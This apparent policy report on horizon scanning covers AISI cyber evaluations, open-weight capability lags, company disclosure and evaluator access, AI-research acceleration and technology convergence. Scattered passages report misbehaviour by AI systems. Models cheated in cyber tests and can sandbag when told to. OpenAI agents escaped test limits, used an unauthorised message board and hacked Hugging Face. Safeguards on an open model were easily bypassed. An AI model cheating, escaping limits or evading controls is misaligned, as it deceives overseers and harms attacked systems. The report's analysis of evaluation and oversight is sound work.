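| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until the horizon reaches eight hours |
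|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | About 9 hours | 23 months |

AISI has made both of these estimates, putting the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. A department that planned on the first estimate would have learned three months later that an eight-hour horizon might arrive 16 months sooner than it expected.

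Some of that revision probably reflects the choice of starting date. The 8-month figure in the Trends Report, which AISI called an upper bound, comes with a chart starting in early 2023. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up then, a curve fitted to the whole period would average the slow years with the fast ones.

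METR's software engineering results support the faster figure. AISI used them to calculate that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR uses its own tasks, so the agreement is some reassurance that AISI's tasks aren't atypical. However, the two organisations test many of the same models, so one unusual release could skew both estimates in the same direction.

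Two new models then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards. At 4.7 months per doubling, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by early April. But Mythos Preview completed all six tasks in the suite that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the fitted curve, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

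AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Any trend projection has this problem, because a curve fitted to past results can't predict a jump, and just after a jump there are too few new results to fit another curve. Scanners can at least publish a range of doubling times and say in advance what result would make them abandon that range. The 4.7-month trend lasted about two months before a model broke it. That is a poor record for a projection, but anyone could see that it had failed, and it is harder to tell when a list of weak signals has failed.

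### How firm the estimate is

The curve is based on only a few models, so AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn. Before Mythos Preview, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the example, that would put the horizon after a year between 84 and 122 minutes. This fairly narrow range suggests that no single model was responsible for the trend.

The evidence from long tasks is weaker because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more. A model that can do 70 per cent of all hacking tasks of that length would have about a 12 per cent chance (0.7⁶) of being able to do all six if AISI had picked them at random. A larger set might include long tasks that are much harder or much easier for models.

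AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, and a different expert might be faster or slower. The effect of any errors depends on which tasks they affect. If every task really takes half as long as AISI estimates, all the time horizons halve but the doubling time stays the same. If AISI overestimates the times for only the long tasks, the newest models look better than they are and progress looks faster than it is.

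A more serious problem is that the suite's longest task takes 12 hours. Once a model passes nearly every task, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both reached that point. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

The token limit makes this problem less severe, but it also means that the published figures understate what the models can do. Without the limit, AISI says, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. In its larger tests, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times this limit, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a larger allowance, so a fixed limit may also hide some of the recent acceleration. In 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier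 models appear to be improving, as well as how capable each model appears.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. After AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service might put in more work than that, so tests could understate what they can do with a model. Cheating could inflate results, because a tester who misses it may credit a model with a skill it never used. In July 2026 AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

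### From short tasks to company networks

Short tasks leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) criticises puzzle-like tests as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack through a long sequence of steps.

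One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. When AISI published its Trends Report in December 2025, models were still struggling with the second and third of nine stages in one of its ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Someone scanning only for new product names would have missed the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

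Both ranges were small and undefended, and their designers had planted a route through each. AISI then built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

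GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

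The conditions favoured the models. AISI had OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so members of the public using the same models would not get the same results. The range had automatic protection, but no human or AI responded to the attack. Some security features were off, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that most organisations have. AISI noted that the company in the range ran everything on its own premises, without cloud services, which is unusual today. However, it said a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

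These conditions make it unsafe to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company. They matter less for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so something improved substantially between the two generations. The perfect scores also mean that AISI has reached the ceiling of another test. It can still use Zero Energy to find out whether one model is faster or cheaper than another, but not to measure how much harder a network either could beat.

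*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's finding, because two networks can both be called hardened and have very different defences, which is a good reason to read the description of a test before the headline. The NCSC considered the Zero Energy result serious enough to act on. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that the progress of frontier models changes their risk calculation.

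### Estimating when a capability will spread

A developer can't recall an open-weight model or stop people from removing its safeguards. For a government worried about crime, the date an ability reaches an open-weight model may therefore matter more than the date it first appears.

Horizon scanners use the lag between open and closed models to estimate when a new ability will be available to download. They give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two release dates. If the lag is five months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January should be available in an open-weight model in about June.

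In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

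AISI warned that these figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. If they did so after the usual lag, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between August and November. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that one had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, so they had some interest in stressing the danger. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

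The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from several cyber tests into one index, found a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This October figure overlaps only with the upper end of AISI's July range. But the two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the lag grew over the summer.

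The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months across general tests. On a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs, it was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A scanner who applied the general figure to hacking might expect the danger two or three months too early, though that is perhaps better than expecting it too late.

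How far Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has caught up with the leading models depends heavily on what counts as catching up. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model well behind the frontier. On average it reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a separate test using 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved 20 times on average.

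Yet Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after any model had first done so. The lag is longer if measured to the point of equal reliability. Which measure is right depends on the danger. The first success matters more when someone can retry cheaply and unnoticed, because they need to succeed only once. The cost of each attempt also matters. AISI found that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

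The danger from openly available models can grow even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the frontier's, and one seven months behind has a horizon about a third as long. Those proportions stay the same while both horizons grow. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an example. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, and Moonshot AI published its weights in November. On three new, better-protected ranges, it performed about as well as Anthropic's best model of June, so it was four or five months behind. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, but that openly available models had become more capable at hacking.

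The lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models, if they have access to them. The lag only describes past releases, and it could change if a Chinese company stopped publishing its weights or a single release closed most of the gap. The count normally starts when a closed model comes out, so it excludes any months when the developer was already using the model privately.

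### What the tests leave out

A test measures only what somebody thought to test. AISI had a large set of hacking tasks ready when Mythos Preview arrived because people had worried for years that AI would become good at it. No capability test would have predicted the public rush to ChatGPT. Open-ended tests are better at revealing the unexpected. In Zero Energy, the models had a goal but no planted route to it, and AISI saw them form and test their own hypotheses in a way it had never seen in its earlier ranges. But this surprise was still about hacking, and the test would not have shown that a model had become unusually good at, say, manipulating elderly people over the telephone.

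Testers can also assess only the models they are given, usually on terms the developer has agreed to. All three models in the Zero Energy report came from OpenAI, and AISI says it expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, the result shows what at least one company's models can do, and another company may have a stronger model that no government has examined. A model could also underperform on purpose. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, though by late 2025 researchers had not detected one doing it unprompted in a test.

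The hardest step is projecting from a simulated network to a real one. Real networks have defenders who notice intruders and react, which makes them harder to attack, but many also have forgotten machines, reused passwords and missing updates, which make them easier. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means. Trials outside the laboratory can help to show how models perform in real conditions. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one in which officials tried frontier models for the government's own cyber defence.

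Records of actual attacks provide another check, but they come later. In September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said these attacks cost less largely because attackers could combine ready-made hacking software with cheap, capable open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

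The timing fits a lag of about five months fairly well, but the NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. They did familiar things faster and more cheaply, which may not have required anything like the abilities AISI measured in the spring. For many organisations, a list of their own unpatched machines would probably have been a better guide to the autumn's attacks than any time horizon.

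## What governments can learn from AI companies

A company can use a new frontier model for months before its customers or government testers see it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that both companies had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

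The sources are anonymous and give no test scores, so a scanner can't tell how much stronger these models are. Some results are public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A scanner could tell from the proof that the model was very good at mathematics, but not whether it could design a virus.

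Governments get less warning when companies use new models privately before releasing them. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before release, and an open-weight model catches up five months after release. Someone who knew about the model from the start would have nine months to prepare, but a government that first saw it on release day would have five. Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, scores on released models might level off while internal models kept improving, and a government that tracked only released models would mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress. British officials warned as early as 2023 that governments would lack full insight into private AI development.

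### Testing before release

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI was among the first to sign, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI then found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and showed that an attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that AISI was testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to tools the public didn't have.

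Testers sometimes see a model before it is finished. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates. An institute with this access can learn of a new ability before the public does. But OpenAI attaches confidentiality and publication terms to outside testing, so the institute may not be able to publish everything it learns.

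A company can also refuse to submit a model for government testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. In December, a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, was asked about a model whose release Anthropic had paused (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", which may be true of most models but not all, and he did not say whether AISI had seen the model in question.

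### What companies publish

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. The company writes the card and largely decides what to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Companies may never write cards for models they don't release.

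Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and has shown outside evaluators a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR, the non-profit that developed the time horizon measure, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. An official who read only the public version could reasonably have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

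METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That disagreement is probably more useful to a horizon scanner than the rest of the review, but it came out in November, more than three months after the date it refers to.

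Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

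Without a legal duty to report incidents, a company decides whether to report them, when, and in how much detail. It also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, so a company with poor monitoring may appear to have a better safety record than a careful one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

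The earlier terms were much more restrictive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

Better access has not yet given the public more evidence. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen people. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October.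 This may be because the work had started in August.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Six people from a private non-profit had therefore seen far more of the evidence than the chair of a parliamentary committee, who had only what was public.

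In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Their work covers training and internal use as well as formal tests, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

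Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks' access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI decides on any request for further access and can ask for redactions. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms do not provide for sending them to a government.

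OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

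### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

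These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The panel can't demand anything from a company directly, although it can ask the Commission to do so. It may therefore be unable to get the evidence it needs to justify an alert without first issuing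 one. This problem is worse for internal models, because the Act largely doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the unredacted versions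 for five years.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face hack qualifies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

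The main federal measure in the United States is an accord that President Trump and six companies reached in September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

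In December the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the year. By the end of January they are due to have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board-level review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under these deadlines, the companies have not agreed to show the public or the government anything except their plans.

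Britain has no law that makes developers submit frontier models for testing, so AISI depends on their cooperation.

| Channel | Timing | Internal models | Legal force | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI and CAISI | Usually before release | Only if the company offers them | Voluntary | Selected findings |
| System cards | On release | Rarely | Partly required by SB 53 | Mostly what the company chooses |
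| Companies' own incident reports | After the event, sometimes by weeks | Yes, if the company chooses | Voluntary beyond the legal minimum | What the company chooses |
| METR at Anthropic | During development | Yes | Voluntary | Conclusions, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | At least one | Voluntary agreement | Results on released models only |
| EU AI Act | From the training threshold onwards | Mostly outside the Act | Binding | Little of what the AI Office receives |
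| SB 53 | On release, and about every three months for internal use | Yes, in summary | Binding | Frameworks and release reports |
| White House accord | First deadlines in December 2026 | Not specified in the deadlines | Voluntary | Plans for technical controls |

SB 53 is the only binding measure in the table that regularly covers internal models, and under it the state receives a company's summary of its own assessment. The evaluators who can check such claims against internal data have access because the companies invited them.

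### Two companies' figures on AI research

Governments particularly want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, because faster research would make every other capability arrive sooner. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

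Anthropic and Google counted different things, so their figures do not show that Anthropic is automating its research and Google is not. Suppose an AI model writes ten changes to a program for an engineer, who corrects eight of them. The AI has written 100 per cent of the first drafts, and a human has contributed to 80 per cent of the changes. The share that the AI "led" could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on what counts as leading. Anthropic's estimate also relied on ratings from its own models.

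Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would not show how much AI sped up the research. If a project takes one week of coding and three weeks of waiting for computers to train a model, an AI that halves the coding time shortens the project only from four weeks to three and a half.

METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has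 doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Google DeepMind said its own capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called using AI to help build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. These statements could both be true if the gains from using AI made up for slower progress elsewhere, or if something changed during the autumn. Outsiders can't tell which without the underlying data. The safest way to use such figures is to track each company's measure over time, as long as its definition stays the same, and not to rank companies against each other.

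### Whether access should be compulsory

Companies have serious reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Publishing a faster research method could also speed up every competitor, so a government worried about the pace of AI has reason not to demand it. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts the case against publication but says it doesn't rule out showing the material to a committee in confidence. He also thinks Anthropic's reasoning supports the concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety. Confidential disclosure still carries some risk, because each additional reader could leak the material or be hacked. An institute with secure computers and technical staff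 is probably a safer recipient than a committee of MPs.

Compulsory rules may also favour the companies that ask for them. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. Large companies may be able to afford to comply when smaller rivals can't. Thresholds like those in SB 53 reduce this problem by exempting most small developers, though they can also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

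Critics of the voluntary system worry about a different kind of capture, in which evaluators become too close to the companies they assess. SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiner. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic may have crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company but doesn't show what would happen after a really damaging report.

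Earlier warning is the strongest reason for a government to want a right of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research would gain work from such a policy, but the dates support its argument. A right of access would also have drawbacks. Company staff may speak less freely to an inspector than to an evaluator the company invited, and AISI's weekly work with OpenAI depended on quick, informal cooperation.

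A horizon scanner could work with much less information than an evaluator needs. A company could report in a short confidential notice that it has a new internal model, when staff began using it and how it scored on a few agreed tests. It would not have to reveal how it trained the model.

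## How scanners look for technologies that combine

A government could know everything about a new AI model and still not foresee what people will do once they connect it to a robot or a machine that makes DNA. The smartphone is an example of technology convergence, in which separate technologies or disciplines together do something none could do alone. Mobile phones, digital cameras, satellite navigation and pocket computers all existed before the smartphone, but someone who followed each closely might still not have predicted the taxi-app industry.

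The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter of its science and technology outlook, distinguishes two processes. In co-evolution, fields stay distinct but speed each other up, as when better chips make AI more powerful. In fusion, fields merge into a new one, such as synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things. Synthetic biology draws on biology, computing and automation and now has its own specialists and laboratories.

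Co-evolution is easier to notice than fusion because it appears as faster progress in fields that already have names. A field formed by fusion may have no name, journal or database category for years. A year after ChatGPT came out, major research databases still lacked terms for many of the technologies behind large language models, according to *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues, 2025).

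Scanners trace the idea of convergence to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who studied how different industries came to depend on the same machine tools. The term became popular in policy in the early 2000s, when American science officials grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science together and expected major advances from combining them. This was partly a prediction and partly a case for funding, and the two have been hard to separate since. The OECD admits that the evidence for policy is still limited.

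### What patents and papers can show

Patent offices label each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. If many new patents carry the codes for both optics and surgery, inventors are probably combining the two. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 2.6 million American patents, using codes for 634 technologies. The average patent involved 1.47 technologies in 1984 and 2.06 in 2018.

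Big fields overlap often just because they are big, so Huang and colleagues compare the number of joint patents with the number that chance would produce. For two technologies, A and B, the ratio is:

S = share of patents with both / (share with A × share with B)

Suppose 20,000 of a million patents involve A and 5,000 involve B. By chance, 100 patents would involve both, so if 300 do, S is 3. If a third technology appears in 10,000 patents, only one patent would involve all three by chance. Ten such patents would therefore give a score of 10, although all ten might come from one company. To avoid high scores based on so few patents, Huang and colleagues keep only combinations whose patent counts are in the top tenth. This suits a study of long-term trends, but a horizon scanner looks for combinations that have few patents so far.

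Citations can give an earlier hint that technologies are combining. If a new patent cites older ones on both batteries and textiles, its inventor is drawing on both fields, even if the patent office files it under only one. Huang and colleagues trained a model to predict which new combinations would appear in the next five years, and citations helped more than shared codes. Using both, the model ranked a real new combination above a false one more than nine times out of ten.

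Real scanning is harder than this test, which included only three false combinations for every real one. The 634 technologies can form about 42 million sets of three, but fewer than 2,000 new combinations of any size appeared in the busiest test period. A model that wrongly accepted one set in a thousand would produce about 42,000 false leads. The model tested also relies heavily on how similar the technologies already are, while Huang and colleagues found that new combinations increasingly join technologies whose patents use dissimilar language. It may therefore do worst on the most surprising combinations.

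The delay is probably a bigger problem for generative AI. Patents take so long to be granted that the main analysis, published in 2025, covers only applications filed up to 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

Preprints appear sooner, and software that reads their text doesn't depend on anyone's codes. Sternfeld and colleagues, some of whom work for the Swiss defence procurement office, used a language model to extract about 21 million short statements from 278,625 preprints on AI and related subjects. Each statement links two things with a verb, such as "retrieval improves chatbots". To see whether two topics were converging, they divided the number of papers that covered both by the number that covered at least one. If 40 out of 400 papers cover both, the overlap is 0.1. A scanner would look for pairs whose overlap keeps rising.

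Several pairs of topics converged quickly after ChatGPT's release, then diverged again in 2024. One overlap that kept growing was between chatbots and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sternfeld and colleagues classed both as emerging transformative technologies as of the end of 2024. By then, people were already using the combination in chatbots with web search. The method did detect the surge in language-model terms about a year and a half before it appeared in patents. But the researchers left it to future work to check whether the technologies they identified would prove transformative, and they tested the method only within AI, not on a combination of AI with a distant field.

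### Scoring how technologies affect each other

Papers and patents record combinations that somebody has already tried. To consider untried combinations, scanners can ask experts how progress in one technology would affect another, and put the answers in a table called a cross-impact matrix. The method dates from 1968. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes a version in which experts estimate how likely each event is, then estimate it again assuming that one of the other events has happened. An expert might estimate a 20 per cent chance of cheap laboratory robots by 2030, but 50 per cent if AI can reliably write the robots' instructions.

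Many experts find scores easier than probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) uses a scale that typically runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The invented scores below show what effect fast progress in the technology on the left would have on each of the others over five years. DNA synthesis means making DNA from a sequence stored on a computer, and a cloud laboratory is one that customers operate over the internet.

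| Fast progress in | AI | DNA synthesis | Laboratory robots | Cloud laboratories | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| DNA synthesis | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Laboratory robots | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Cloud laboratories | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 5 |
| **Total received** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 21 |

AI gets a 3 for its effect on robots because it could write and correct their instructions. Robots get a 3 for their effect on cloud laboratories, which consist largely of robots. Cloud laboratories are influenced the most, with a total of 7, so a scanner who wants early warning about them should also watch the other three technologies. Robots and cloud laboratories influence each other most strongly, which makes them the most likely pair to co-evolve.

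Weimer-Jehle adds a test of which futures are consistent. Suppose each technology can advance either fast or slowly, and a slow one holds the others back by as much as a fast one would help them. If AI and robots advance fast while DNA synthesis and cloud laboratories advance slowly, the influences on cloud laboratories are +2 from AI, +3 from robots and −2 from DNA synthesis. The total is +3, so cloud laboratories should be advancing fast, and this future is inconsistent.

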